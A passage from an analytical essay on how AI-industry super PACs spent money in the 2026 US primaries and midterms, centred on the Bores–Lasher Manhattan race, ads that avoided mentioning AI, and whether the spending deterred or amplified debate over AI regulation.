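Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had picked him as his successor, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help him. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, about two-thirds of it from the AI groups.

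Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. A voter who wanted AI companies to publish their safeguards had little reason to prefer either man on that issue, so the result can't show whether supporting AI regulation wins or loses votes. A race between Bores and an opponent of the RAISE Act would have been a much better test.

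There is little local evidence of how much voters cared about AI. The Verge Today describes an informal canvass by the New Yorker, which found residents just as concerned about affordability, Israel, opposing Trump and the future of the Democratic Party as about AI. People who stop to talk to a reporter may follow politics more closely than their neighbors do. Still, the findings are consistent with national surveys, in which people are interested in AI but don't rank it first.

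### What the ads said

Leading the Future first attacked Bores over AI, arguing in an early ad that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public. By January it had turned to immigration. Bores had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data company whose customers include ICE, and a new ad accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for the agency. Think Big had spent nearly $120,000 on its first attack ad in December and had already spent $326,000 on the new one, according to City & State (2026).

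Bores said that he had never worked on the ICE contract and had quit because he objected to it. He demanded in a letter that the super PAC stop running the ad. The accusation was odd because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's founding backers. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the network, defended the choice of subject in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), saying it would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary. He evidently thought ICE would anger Manhattan Democrats more than a patchwork of state laws would.

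Both networks made similar choices elsewhere. Most ads from AI super PACs in the Texas primaries did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), although American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising for one Republican candidate there. In Oregon, an ad funded with AI money praised Representative Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs (ArcaMax). Carson explained why to NBC News: "We know AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" (quoted in Intelligibberish, 2026).

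An ad about drug prices can help elect someone who will vote for or against AI rules, but its viewers learn nothing about those rules. Groups could therefore spend tens of millions of dollars on an election without making AI more salient to voters. The winner also can't claim that voters approved of her position on AI, since neither she nor her backers told them about it.

### The general election

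Leading the Future had $31 million in hand in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still be ahead, but it never came. By October 26 the network had put only $7.4 million into general-election races and still had $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that 5% of what AI super PACs had spent directly on candidates had gone to contested general-election races. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Leading the Future spent about $10 million in total on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It finished with just over $20 million unspent.

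Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, because a candidate whose opponent is attacking data centers may not want to be seen with AI money. But super PACs also have other reasons to prefer safe seats. A super PAC that wants allies in Congress gains little from backing a losing candidate, and a network that works with both parties has reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress.

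The main exception was the South Carolina Senate race, in which the Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent over the industry's support. American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost by 51.1% to 46.7%. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. The money also covered Graham's primary runoff, which partly explains why spending on this race was so high when so little went to contested general elections.

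The table shows other spending in close races, using figures from Sataua and White. Some of this money went to the candidates' primaries. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two networks.

| Race | AI group | Candidate it helped | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and an allied super PAC | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
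| Montana's 1st district | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida's 25th district | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Alabama's 2nd district | Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Florida's 25th district | Public First | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
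| Colorado's 8th district | Public First | Manny Rutinel (D), through ads against his opponent | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |

Seven of the eight Republicans lost and both Democrats won. In Florida, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat the Republican supported by Public First. A candidate's party predicts these results far better than the ad funders' position on AI, as one would expect in a landslide.

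### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs often publish the share of their candidates who won, but that share can be high even if their spending had no effect. For example, a network that backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and ten in toss-up races would expect about 45 wins out of 50, a success rate of 90%, even if its ads changed nobody's vote.

The cryptocurrency industry did something similar in 2026. Its main super PAC network, Fairshake, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how competitive they were. White is a critic of both industries, but her method is easy to check because she counts a race as competitive if it was rated "toss-up" or "lean" (White, *Election results*). Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5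 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost.

Public First's side won two of its four races in the table above, a record that is just as hard to interpret. Ricketts was an incumbent in a state that usually elects Republicans, so Public First can take little credit for his victory. It would be equally unfair to blame the network for backing Republicans in a very bad year for the party. Four races are also far too few to judge a network by.

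A better measure would be the difference in results between supported candidates and similar candidates without support. Even that comparison would be difficult, because super PACs choose whom to help. If they pick candidates who are already rising in private polls, those candidates will outperform others even if the ads have no effect. Ads that do help will look ineffective if the super PACs choose candidates who are losing ground.

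Many accounts of the election also combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, which makes the AI industry's losses look bigger than they were. White's total for both industries is $250 million, of which about $170 million came from crypto. In the twelve competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election, she counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the crypto industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. The AI money she lists in the lost races adds up to about $7 million, more than half of it in South Carolina.

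### What the two sides say they achieved

Stan reports that Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The South Carolina race supports that description better than most of the others. The Republicans the network backed in Alabama and Florida lost, and it had lost its most expensive race of the year in June. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Public First did help unseat a Republican in Colorado, where Larsen's super PAC had also spent $977,000 supporting the Democrat in his primary.

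When Axios asked Leading the Future about Bores's defeat, Vlasto said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the defeat. The network may also have seen no point in celebrating because the winner had sponsored the same law as Bores. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

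In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

### Can money keep the issue quiet?

A super PAC can influence policy without winning many races if other politicians fear becoming its next target. White told Michigan Public that a single junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that one of the super PACs' major aims was to send a message to other candidates. Kovacevich described one network's message as a threat to go after anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and the other's as a promise of support.

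Such a threat should work best when few voters are paying attention. In the earlier example of a House district with 300,000 voters, supporting testing improved a candidate's margin by only about 0.2 points if one in ten of the undecided voters knew where the candidates stood. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a super PAC will attack her for it, and that the attack would reduce her margin by 3 points, her expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. That is slightly more than she would gain, so she keeps quiet. If all the undecided voters knew the candidates' positions, she would gain 2.3 points, and the same threat would not stop her.

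The example also shows why an attacker would leave AI out of its ads. If the super PAC attacks her over immigration, she loses 3 points and gains only 0.2 from her position on testing, a net loss of 2.8. If the super PAC uses the attack to tell every undecided voter that she wants AI tested, she gains back 2.3 points, and her net loss is only 0.7. Culpepper described this kind of politics, in which business does well as long as the public isn't paying attention.

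Deterrence is hard to observe because a candidate who decides not to mention AI testing leaves no record of the decision. Few candidates campaigned on testing in 2026, which is consistent with deterrence. But they would also have avoided the subject if they thought prices and data centers would win more votes.

The spending did not deter some politicians. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite pressure from the White House. He then criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. Lasher kept his position on AI rules after Leading the Future spent $8 million against a rival who shared it. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act less than two months after Bores lost. But the bill would override some state laws, so Leading the Future may not have seen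 it as hostile.

A threat to spend against lawmakers also works only if they keep believing it. Fairshake took credit when Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, and White argues that much of its power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it. Brown's return in 2026 weakened that fear. Leading the Future has no comparable victory. It held back most of its remaining money in the fall, and it lost the race on which it spent the most.

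### Can money make the issue louder?

The opposite theory is that spending on this scale draws attention to a dispute voters would otherwise have missed. It follows from Schattschneider's argument that a fight changes when onlookers join in. Bores made a version of this case when he conceded. He said he hadn't entered the race to make a point about AI, but that "a handful of oligarchs" had decided to make an example of it, and he called the result a "huge and unprecedented fight" (Fortune, 2026).

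Calvin said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. The timing gives this some support. The network began attacking Bores in December, and he had become a front-runner by late spring although his campaign didn't place its first ad until May 11, according to The Verge Today. Leading the Future had spent an estimated $2.4 million by then. News coverage of billionaires attacking Bores probably helped him a good deal.

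But candidates in open races often poll low at first and rise as voters learn their names. Public First and Larsen also ended up spending about twice as much to help Bores as Leading the Future spent to stop him, so their ads could explain much of his support. Separating these causes would require frequent polls of the district that asked voters what they had seen and why they had changed their minds.

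It is also unclear whether the attention extended to AI policy. At a debate in early June, Lasher accused Bores of telling "half the story", because he complained about the company spending against him but not about Anthropic or the crypto billionaire spending for him. Fortune (2026) reports that another rival, Jack Schlossberg, said the regulation Bores proposed would be "a dream come true" for technology companies. By then the candidates were arguing about whose money was worse, and a voter could follow that argument without learning what the RAISE Act requires or whether it makes companies test their models.

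National polls show no large effect either. The Manhattan race and nearly all the other primaries took place between December 2025 and August 2026. In Navigator's surveys, AI rose much less as a priority during that period than in the following two months, when AI super PACs were spending much less.

The two theories may apply to different races. The Manhattan race had national reporters, a candidate who wanted to talk about AI, and two rich networks on opposite sides, so the spending itself became news. In most of the other races, one network paid for ads about drug companies or immigration supporting a candidate who was likely to win anyway. Few voters there could have known that AI was the reason for the ads, and the candidates had no reason to tell them.
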